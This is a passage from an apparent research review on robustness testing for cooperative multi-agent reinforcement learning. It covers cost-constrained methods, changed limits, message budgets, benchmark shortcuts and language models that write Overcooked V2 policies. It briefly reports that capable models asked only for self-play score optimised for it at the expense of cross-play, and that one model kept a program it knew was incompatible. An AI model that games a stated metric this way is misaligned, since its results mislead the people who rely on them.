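They also added a cost to SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, equal to the number of units the team loses. Because a team could avoid this cost by running away, surviving units also count towards it if any enemies remain at the end. With a cost limit of 0, the team therefore has to win every battle without losing a unit.

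### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues proposed two methods for keeping a team within its limits. One of them, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time, in random order. Each agent looks for the policy change with the highest predicted reward, given the changes that earlier agents have just made. The agent's predicted cost must stay within the limit, and its new policy must stay close to the old one because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. If the policy breaks the limit anyway, the agent makes an update aimed only at reducing cost.

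Gu and colleagues proved that an idealised version of MACPO never lowers the expected return and stays within the limits after every update. The practical version relies on approximations, so it can break a limit and have to recover.

MAPPO-Lagrangian puts a price on cost instead. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the general form for one shared limit. The team maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

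where $J_R$ is its expected return, $J_C$ its expected cost and $\lambda \ge 0$ the price. After each round of training, the price changes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

With a cost limit of $d = 25$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, a cost of 45 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.2 and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The team can exceed its limit while the multiplier is still adjusting.

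Setting the penalty weight well is difficult. Shmueli and Shperberg used their method, CA-MAMBA, to train teams at fixed weights in a battle between two groups of eight soldiers. With a weight of 0, the teams won 63% of battles at an average cost of 5.28. With a weight of 1, they won 97% at a cost of 1.75. With a weight of 5, they learned to avoid fighting, won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8.

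A shared cost also doesn't show which agent caused a violation. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three robots carry a load towards an obstacle, and one should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same cost, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. SafeDiSTL calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation and divides the cost in proportion. In the load-carrying task, its rate of safe successes was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods.

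### From 2021 to 2026

In the 2021 experiments, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly reduced costs to about zero, even when they started with unsafe policies. Three methods without constraints often broke the limits, but one of them, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task.

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are still common baselines, but newer methods learn faster. CA-MAMBA trains mostly in a learned simulator that predicts costs as well as rewards. After a million steps on the robot tasks, it earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as either older method. All three met the cost limit of 25 by then, but the older two had near-zero costs because their robots had barely learned to move.

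Tighter cost limits are still hard to meet. Shmueli and Shperberg set a limit of zero on 12 SMAC maps, and only MAPPO-Lagrangian met it, on one map. CA-MAMBA can also far exceed a limit during training. On one task with a limit of 25, its average cost reached 83 before falling to 17.4.

### Trained for 25, tested at 10

These experiments use the same limit in training and testing, so they measure compliance with that limit, not whether a team can cope with a new one. Shmueli and Shperberg trained new teams to get results for tighter limits.

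Suppose the cost limit drops from 25 to 10 after training. The published costs show which teams would meet the new limit if they kept behaving as before. All of these teams trained with a limit of 25. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained for 10 million steps, and CA-MAMBA trained for one million.

| Task | MACPO: reward, cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | CA-MAMBA: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
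| Ant, two agents | 798, 10.5 | 1580, 1.4 | 1836, 17.4 |
| Ant, four agents | 1287, 23.6 | 1866, 0.1 | 1574, 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 1374, 22.0 | 1141, 0.0 | 2527, 16.6 |

All nine average costs are below the original limit of 25, but only four are below 10. MAPPO-Lagrangian would meet a limit of 10 on all three tasks because its costs were already close to zero relative to 25. It also earned the least reward on HalfCheetah, so it may have been too cautious there. On Ant with four agents, however, it had both the lowest cost and the highest reward.

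None of these teams would respond to the change, because the limit $d$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ shape the policy during training but are not inputs to it. If the city raised the limit to 50 instead, the robots would not run any faster.

To tell whether a team has adapted to a new limit or is just being cautious, a tester could compare its reward with that of a team trained for that limit. However, the team trained for the limit may not meet it either. When Shmueli and Shperberg trained CA-MAMBA on HalfCheetah with a limit of 5, its cost was about 18, slightly higher than with a limit of 25, because the penalty weight on cost rose too slowly. With the weight fixed at 1, all six runs met the limit of 5 and earned about the same reward as the runs that missed it. A tester should therefore compare against the best team available for the new limit.

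An operator could also meet a limit on average cost without further training by alternating between policies across episodes. On HalfCheetah, using the MACPO policy in 45% of episodes and the MAPPO-Lagrangian policy in the rest would give an average cost of $0.45 \cdot 22.0 = 9.9$ and an average reward of about 1,246. The average cost in the MACPO episodes would still be 22, so this would not help if each episode had to stay below 10.

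### Giving the policy its limit

A policy can respond to a new limit if the limit is one of its inputs. Research on single agents has tested this for several years. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a policy on recorded episodes with different total costs, then tested it with various cost limits without retraining. The policy's actual cost closely followed the limit. A simpler method that imitated the recordings worked adequately for limits within the range of the data, but above that range its cost rose sharply in one task and its reward fell in others.

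*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the idea to agents that learn by acting, and tested them under limits they had not trained with. On harder tasks, *GAS* (2026) found that the 2023 transformer exceeded tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones. The GAS method did better under both.

Tests with changed limits are not standard even for single agents. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included several methods that can adapt to new limits but compared them all at a limit of 5.

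Testers also need to choose the new limit carefully. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trained agents with a limit of 20 on every task, instead of setting a suitable one for each. On two tasks, every method's return fell to nearly zero, so the results didn't show which methods were better.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to a single agent's state, but an agent in a team may not know how much of a shared budget its teammates have used. Suppose three robots share 60 units of water and each has used 15. Only 15 units remain, but a robot that sees only its own use might think there are 45. A test that changes a team's budget should therefore specify what each agent knows about its teammates' use.

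### Changing the rule itself

Sometimes the limit stays the same but a different action becomes forbidden. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives teams a randomly drawn rule in plain English for each episode, such as to avoid blue obstacles. Language models summarise the rule and estimate whether an agent has broken it. The teams broke far fewer rules than teams using other methods and earned similar rewards.

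This method is a better starting point than a fixed cost because it varies the rules during training. To test robustness to a new rule, a tester would also have to keep some rules out of training. Rewording a rule used in training would not be enough, because the method trains its language model to treat rules about the same object as similar.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) moves the forbidden areas between phases while a single agent keeps learning, so it tests adaptation through further training. Its success rates before and after a move are not directly comparable, since the new forbidden area might, for instance, block the only path and make success impossible.

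When a rule changes during an episode, timing matters too. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) distinguishes agents that follow an outdated rule from agents that have the new rule but too little time to act on it. If the fire service cuts the water budget to 60 after the crew has used 70, no policy can comply. A fair test would measure how much water the crew uses after the cut.

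### Smaller message budgets

Tests that change a team's limits after training are easiest to find in research on communication. Even there, "robustness" often means something else. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, define an agent's message budget as

$$\sigma \times k \times d_m \le \beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team that receives its messages, $k$ the number of messages per step and $d_m$ how many numbers each contains. An agent that sends two messages of eight numbers to half the team needs a budget of $0.5 \cdot 2 \cdot 8 = 8$. They tested seven budgets from 1 to 64, but trained each method again for every budget. Their results help a designer choose a method for a slow network, but don't show what happens when a network slows down after training.

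*Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests trained teams at different bandwidths. Three simulated robots inspect objects and send each other messages of 32 numbers. When bandwidth is limited, only the first part of each message arrives; at 10%, that is three numbers. The paper's method, AH-VIB, trains agents to put the most useful information first. It had the best average return at 10% and 25% of the bandwidth, while an older method, CommNet, was slightly better at 75% and 100%.

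These teams had already trained with low bandwidth, however. Each training episode had a random bandwidth, with an average of 30%. The distribution implies that about 130 of the 2,500 training episodes had less than 10% of the bandwidth and only about three had more than 75%, so the teams had less practice with high bandwidth than with low. Vindbjerg and colleagues also describe a harder test in which bandwidth falls from full to zero within an episode, but report no results for it.

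*MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Huang and Shen, 2026) limits the distance over which robots can communicate. If the robots spread out too far, the team splits into groups that cannot exchange messages, and robots from different groups may choose the same task. Wang and colleagues compared methods at several ranges. In medium-sized problems with an intermediate range, their method completed about 4% more tasks than either of two earlier ones. This comparison shows which method does best at a given range, but not how much a team's performance would drop if its range shrank after training.

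Testers can also change the limit on message length for language models without retraining them. In *TeamGym* (2026), teams using GPT-5.5 succeeded in 55.3% of tasks when messages could contain up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and in 78.6% when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

A tighter message budget matters only if the lost part of the message was useful. In one experiment in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), doubling the budget reduced the share of truncated messages from 89% to 28%, but accuracy rose only from 81.9% to 83.3%, or one more correct answer out of 72. A team can therefore appear robust to a smaller budget because the task requires little communication.

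## Whether altered benchmarks require the skill they are meant to test

A test is valid for a skill if doing well on it requires that skill. When a team keeps its score after a tester changes its partner or its kitchen, the result shows that the team has the skill the change was supposed to test only if the test is valid. Otherwise, agents may have found a shortcut that earns a good score without the skill. Low scores can also mislead, because agents may fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill.

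### High scores from agents that see nothing

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a small game in which such a shortcut appears, even though the game looks like a good test of whether agents can anticipate one another. In this Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step, and the team earns reward for correct predictions.

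But the agents can also make themselves easy to predict. If all four always choose action 2 and always predict action 2, every prediction is correct and nobody has to look at anyone. To find out whether agents do something like this, the researchers also trained blind agents, which received no observations at all, not even of their own past actions. These were the average scores:

| Agents | All four trained together | Two replaced by agents with fixed behaviour |
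|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents earned about 90% of the best score. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents, the sighted agents could see what their new neighbours were doing but had never learned to use that information, so they did no better than the blind ones.

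The original game gave agents no reason to observe their partners, but the same kind of network could learn to do so when the task required it. The researchers trained new agents with two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles and predict the next action, while blind agents failed.

### Why new partners fail in Overcooked

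A low score is misleading in another small game, the Button Game from *OvercookedV2*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. An odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

Suppose there are ten buttons and each Alice settles on one at random during training. Her own Bob only has to memorise two bulbs to get 10 points every time. A Bob from another training run recognises the bulbs one time in ten and otherwise guesses, so he averages $0.1 \cdot 10 + 0.9 \cdot 0 = 1$ point. He scores low because he hasn't learned most of the bulbs. The two players have nothing to agree on, since a Bob who knows all the bulbs can work out the animal from any of them. In the experiment, a Bob who had trained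 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice. His cross-play score rose because he had seen all the bulbs, although he had learned nothing about dealing with a partner's conventions.

The researchers suspected that much the same happens in the original Overcooked. A cook whose partner always leaves plates on one counter may not know what to do when a new partner leaves them on another. To test this, they trained ten teams by ordinary self-play in each of the five standard kitchens, and another ten by self-play with extra starting states. For the second group, they repeatedly paired agents from different teams, saved every tenth state of those games, and had each team begin its own practice episodes from the saved states. This gave agents practice in situations that other partners create, but they could not develop conventions with those partners because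 they still trained only with their own teammates.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

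In Counter Circuit, some pairs failed completely without the added states. Adding them eliminated these complete failures and raised the cross-play score from 36% to 76% of the self-play score. In Forced Coordination, it rose from 69% to 97%. Most of the failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions.

The paper's claim that this nearly closed the gap in every kitchen is slightly overstated. Coordination Ring still had a gap of 71 points, perhaps because the cooks can go round it in either direction. The saved states also came from games between the same teams that later played together in the test. Using them is fine for diagnosing why these teams failed, but it doesn't show that they would do well with a partner from outside the group.

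Cross-play can also be too easy. In Cramped Room, ordinary teams did almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. But when people played in that kitchen with the agents from Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration and put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. These weren't the agents tested in cross-play, but cross-play can't reveal this weakness in a kitchen where separately trained agents all behave alike.

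### What Overcooked V2 changed

*OvercookedV2* concludes that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Both agents see the whole kitchen, so neither needs to share information, and most kitchen layouts have few equally good strategies. An agent that can handle unusual situations will usually work well with a partner it has not trained with.

In the redesign, each cook sees only nearby squares and there are several ingredients and recipes. An indicator displays the current recipe, but in the new layouts only one cook can see it. Starting positions can vary, and a wrong delivery can cost points. The six new layouts come in three kinds, each with a simple and a harder version:

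- **Grounded coordination:** the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, at a small cost.
- **Test-time protocol formation:** there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. They can use this to work out what each other's signals mean.
- **Demo cook:** the informed cook can show what to make by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

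The grounded layouts extend a game that does require a decision about conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which Alice again sees a cat or a dog, but has only one light, which she can switch on or leave off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either convention, "on means cat" or "on means dog", earns 10 points if the players share it and loses 10 if they don't. If strangers are equally likely to hold either convention, using the light earns $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 0$ on average, while removing the wall always earns $10 - 5 = 5$. Unlike in the Button Game, Bob can't learn what the light means by seeing it more often.

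The same training methods had serious trouble in the new layouts:

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play: self-play agents | Cross-play: added states | Cross-play: other-play | Cross-play: fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
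| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In four layouts, self-play agents paired with strangers scored below zero, which is worse than standing still. Adding states was no longer enough, which supports the claim that these layouts test something other than handling unfamiliar situations. The exception is the simple demo kitchen, where the added states tripled the cross-play score, so much of the difficulty there still seems to come from unfamiliar situations.

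### An audit of 37 scenarios

A redesigned benchmark can remove one shortcut and leave others. In 2026, Tessera and colleagues audited 37 scenarios for shortcuts, drawn from the Multi-Particle Environments, Hanabi, both versions of Overcooked, SMAX and MaBrax. SMAX is a faster imitation of the StarCraft benchmark, with maps in the style of SMAC and SMACv2. In MaBrax, several agents control different joints of one robot. The agents were trained with MAPPO or with IPPO, a similar method in which each agent has its own critic.

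A Dec-POMDP is supposed to be hard because agents must remember what they have seen and coordinate without seeing everything. The audit's most direct check is to train the same kind of team with and without memory and compare the returns:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RNN}}$ is a recurrent network, which keeps a summary of earlier observations, and $\pi_{\text{FF}}$ is a feed-forward network, which receives only the current one. Each configuration had ten training runs, and a statistical test was used to check whether the difference was reliably above zero.

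The other checks use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{H}(X) - \mathbb{H}(X \mid Y),$$

where $\mathbb{H}(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$. Suppose a robot sees a lamp that is equally likely to be red or green, then drives to a junction and turns left for red or right for green. At the junction the lamp is out of sight, so an observer who knows only what the robot currently sees has one bit of uncertainty about its turn. The robot's memory of the lamp removes all of it. The mutual information between memory and action, given the current observation, is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

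Write $O_t^i$ for what agent $i$ observes at step $t$, $A_t^i$ for its action and $M_t^i$ for its history before that step. The main measures are then:

| Property | Measure | What a positive value should mean |
|---|---|---|
| History use | $I(M_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$ | Memory affects the agent's action |
| Private information | $I(M_t^i, O_t^i; A_t^j \mid M_t^j, O_t^j)$ | What agent $i$ knows helps to predict agent $j$'s action, beyond what $j$ knows |
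| Simultaneous coordination | $I(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$ | The agents' actions match in ways their observations don't explain |
| Coordination over time | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(M_t^i; A_t^j \mid M_t^j)$ | Agent $i$'s past helps to predict what agent $j$ does next |

A scenario passes the memory criterion if memory reliably raises the return and the team with memory uses its history. For each information measure, the researchers shuffled the agents' actions within episodes and counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the average for shuffled data for at least one agent under one training configuration. This rule is lenient because an estimate could exceed that average about half the time even when the property is absent. A scenario that fails is therefore more informative than one that passes.

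| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

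Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). This share depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, because memory helped in none of the 16 Overcooked kitchens but in 16 of the other 21 scenarios. Only the Multi-Particle Environments met all four criteria in every scenario, but they are the simplest of these benchmarks, and the audit included just three of their tasks.

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so memory was unlikely to help. The result for Overcooked V2 is more surprising, since its new layouts hide the recipe from one cook. But the audit scores teams that trained together, and such a team can settle on a signal like "an onion on the middle counter means onion soup". The uninformed cook then only has to look at the counter. With an unfamiliar partner, the cook would have to remember which signals led to correct deliveries. The same kitchen can therefore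 require memory in cross-play but not in self-play, so testers have to judge validity for the game and the choice of partners together.

A finding that memory didn't help also doesn't prove that the task doesn't need it. A perfect learner could ignore its memory, so having memory should never lower the score. Yet in Asymmetric Advantages, the typical team with memory earned 220 points less than the team without it. The networks with memory were evidently harder to train, which could hide a real benefit elsewhere. The audit also attributes the Hanabi result to the two training methods failing to make good use of memory.

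A deeper problem is that the information measures can be positive when their true values are zero. An agent without memory chooses its action from its current observation alone, so its true value for history use is zero. But in one SMAX battle, the published estimate is 0.07 for a team without memory and 0.05 for a team with it (as shares of the remaining uncertainty). The private-information measure should also be zero once training has ended, because each agent then acts only on its own history. Someone who knew that history exactly would learn nothing more about the agent's action from a teammate's history. Positive values must come from approximations, such as incomplete summaries of the history or errors in the estimates.

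The measure still has some use. It was positive in 20% of the original Overcooked kitchens and 82% of those in Overcooked V2, as one would expect after a redesign that hides information. But it can't isolate private information as its name suggests, and it is one of the four criteria that only the Multi-Particle tasks met throughout. The comparison of returns with and without memory is the stronger part of the audit.

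In tests that add noise to observations, a team that barely uses them has little performance to lose. It may therefore look robust for the same reason that the blind agents did well in the Prediction Game. The evidence is limited to two Multi-Particle tasks, in which the researchers added noise to the observations of teams without memory. The team whose actions depended more on its observations lost more of its performance.

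These results all describe policies trained with IPPO and MAPPO. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that another training method could produce a different profile in the same scenario. Its policies might use memory in ways that these policies did not, or use a shortcut that makes memory unnecessary.

### Language models that write policies

Late in 2026, a different kind of agent did far better on Overcooked V2. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as computer programs. A model received a description of the game and had up to two hours to write a program, run games that paired the program with a copy of itself, and revise it. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

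The researchers ran each model six times, with differently worded instructions each time and no access to the other runs. They scored the resulting programs by inter-seed cross-play. They also used Yokai, a game in which players arrange face-down cards so that each colour forms a connected group. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and gives or prepares a hint. The players must decide for themselves when the groups are complete.

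| Task | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
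| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

All four models beat every earlier method in all six Overcooked V2 layouts. They also did so in every version of Yokai, except that GPT-5.6 Sol fell narrowly short in one. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 in nine-card Yokai with imperfect memory, though over only 25 games. Programs written by different models also worked well together, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 8 and 4 in the two test-time layouts.

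These results reverse an earlier finding by Hayler and colleagues, who had models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro write policies as programs in a single attempt. Those programs coordinated poorly even in very simple games. Better models and the chance to revise both seem to have improved coordination. GPT-6 Astra's single attempts beat the strongest methods based on reinforcement learning in nine of ten tasks. In all 30 comparisons by Chirra and colleagues, programs revised after test games did better than their first versions.

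The results also depended on instructing the models to expect independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. When the researchers asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at pursuing whichever goal they were given.

### Prior knowledge of the benchmark

A language model may have read about a benchmark during training, which would be another shortcut. Chirra and colleagues therefore asked several models about Overcooked V2. No model could redraw a layout exactly, but Claude Fable 5.1 named all six layouts, while GPT-6 Astra named none and couldn't describe what made them difficult. The two models' programs still had similar cross-play scores, averaging about 176 and 170 over the six layouts.

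The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra scored 66 and 77 when paired with each other. Agents trained by self-play scored 31 and 36, but 90 and 80 with their own partners. Because these kitchens were new, memorised solutions to the published layouts can't explain the results.

More general prior knowledge might help agents coordinate. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may both find it natural that a marker on the left means the first recipe. Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on shared ideas about what actions mean. Using such knowledge is therefore a legitimate way to coordinate, but it will help less with a partner that doesn't share it.

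The Hanabi results include test partners of that kind. The AH2AC2 bots were trained on human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot is a hand-written program that follows the "H-group" conventions many human players use.

| Policy | With itself | Inter-seed cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, trained to act more randomly | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
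| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, told the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

In inter-seed cross-play, IPPO agents from separate training runs scored 24.43 out of 25 together, but they scored only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. They outscored the programs by Claude Fable 5.1 on the inter-seed measure, yet those programs did far better with both kinds of outside partner. This suggests that inter-seed cross-play can rank methods in the wrong order.

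Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored nearly three times as much with the Will-Hanabi bot as off-belief learning did, even without a description of the bot's conventions. With the description, they came close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The hybrid, a neural network that learns through self-play while imitating a program written by GPT-6 Astra, did best with both outside partners and kept almost all of the self-play score. These are the most convincing results in the paper because the partners didn't come from language models, but the best scores depended on knowing the partner's conventions in advance.

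A model that programs well also doesn't necessarily show good judgement in other settings. When models played the cat-and-dog game by choosing each action themselves, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. This rate fell to about 5% when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was a copy of itself, although the copies had no consistent convention to rely on. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, yet its programs did well in the grounded kitchens, which pose a longer version of the same problem. A model has more chances to notice a mistake when it spends two hours writing and testing a policy than when it has to act at once.

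### Conventions formed during play

The test-time layouts are supposed to require agents to form a convention while they play, and some of the programs can clearly do this. In one by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner adds to the pot. The cook records how the partner responds to each signal and reuses the signals that worked. If the partner does nothing, the cook tries another signal. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the partner's side of the program can treat the change as a correction and put the unwanted dish aside.

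In a program by Claude Fable 5.1, the uninformed cook assigns a probability to each of 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing. It updates these probabilities based on how the signals change around deliveries.

It is harder to tell how much this ability contributed to the scores. Several programs begin with a signal based on position, such as the left side for the first recipe and the right side for the second. If most runs start with the same signal, the programs can score well without adapting. Chirra and colleagues treat the high scores as evidence that the programs adapt to each other, but did not test the programs with the adaptive parts switched off. Another check would be to pair each program with a partner that uses the opposite signals. A program that adapts should lose a few deliveries and then recover, while one that relies on the usual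 signal would keep making the wrong soup.

The programs can adapt only within limits that the models set when writing them. Claude Fable 5.1 tested one of its programs with alternative partners it had also written. It added a rule for switching to another signal if the partner seemed confused, but the program remained incompatible with a partner that used the number of markers as its signal. The model noted the problem and kept the program.

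### What the programs knew in advance

The models wrote a separate program for each task, using a description that covered almost everything except the partner. It gave the rules, the layout, the possible observations and actions, the reward and the conditions that end an episode. GPT-6 Astra's program for the simple grounded kitchen contains the coordinates of the recipe button and of four usable counters. It also stops pressing the button when too few of the episode's 400 steps remain to make another soup. The model's Yokai program assumes 16 cards in four colours, and its two-player Hanabi program assumes five cards per hand.

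The models had therefore not seen the two new kitchens, but the programs were specific to them, whereas in other tests a trained team enters a kitchen it has never seen. If the button moved by one square, the program for the simple grounded kitchen would send the player to the wrong place. The number of players was also fixed and known. Chirra and colleagues repeated the Hanabi test with three, four and five players, and the Will-Hanabi bot again scored well, but no player joined or left during a game.

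This may matter little for some uses. If a warehouse changes its floor plan overnight, a model could write a new program before the robots start work in the morning. That would be adaptation through further development, and two hours is a short time for it. But if a shelf falls across an aisle during a shift, the robots have only the program they are already running. A test of the first case would change the layout, give the model the new description and measure how long it takes to write a new program. A test of the second would change the layout after the program was finished.

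Agents might also have different or mistaken descriptions of the same task. Standard zero-shot coordination assumes that each agent knows the exact problem, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption by giving each agent only a noisy version of the problem. Agents trained this way on many related problems learned to coordinate well with new partners without knowing the exact problem.

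The coding agents could take a similar test. The description given to one model could list the cooking time as 20 steps and another's as 25, or one description could leave out a counter. Their programs would then have to handle a partner that acts sensibly on different information, and a kitchen that doesn't quite match the description.

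## The argument that altered benchmarks do not match open-ended scenarios

In their 2023 survey, Yuan and colleagues criticise altered benchmarks in two sentences. They write that robustness tests for cooperative agents often modify closed environments, and that such tests "lack compatibility with various challenges posed by different open-ended scenarios". They don't explain why, define "open-ended" or name a scenario that the tests fail to match. The claim is plausible, but it is their reason for proposing new testbeds, so they should have argued for it more fully.

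### The claim as an argument

One way to fill in the missing steps is this:

1. Most robustness tests for cooperative agents alter a benchmark made for a closed environment.
2. Each test varies one or two factors, within a range that the designer has fixed.
3. In an open-ended scenario, many factors change together, in ways nobody listed, and partly because of what the agents do.
4. Success under one kind of change says little about success under another.

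Therefore, good scores on altered benchmarks do not establish that a team would be robust in an open-ended scenario.

Even if the conclusion is right, a team with good scores may still be robust. The conclusion also doesn't apply to teams that fail the tests. If success usually carries over from one kind of change to another, so that teams that cope with new partners also cope with new buildings and new rules, narrow tests may be good enough even for a messy world.

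### What makes a scenario open-ended

A foraging game altered so that teammates come and go is already an open environment. The argument therefore holds for this game only if "open-ended" means more than changing teammates.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, policies or situations. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T > t$, a harder item comes later:

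$$\exists\, T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more items always helps. For all $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its later events get harder to predict from any fixed amount of experience, but more experience makes them easier to predict. Suppose a fire chief who has watched two fire seasons would misjudge 10% of the fires in season 3 and 40% of those in season 6. Once she has watched five seasons, her error for season 6 drops to 15%. If this pattern continues, the fires are open-ended for her.

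Static on a television screen doesn't meet the definition because an observer soon learns its distribution and has nothing left to discover. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels doesn't meet it either, because the earlier channels don't help to predict each new channel.

A system can have either openness or open-endedness without the other. If three firefighting robots leave at random times to refill, the crew has agent openness, but an observer who has learned how often they leave will see nothing new. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended. Its successive policies kept surprising experts, who could learn from them, although the board, the rules and the number of players never changed.

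Learnability also matters for testing because, if new situations had nothing in common with earlier ones, no training could prepare a team for them and a test would mostly measure luck. A team can prepare for an open-ended scenario through experience of that scenario, and training on a benchmark helps only to the extent that the benchmark resembles it.

### Where robustness tests come from

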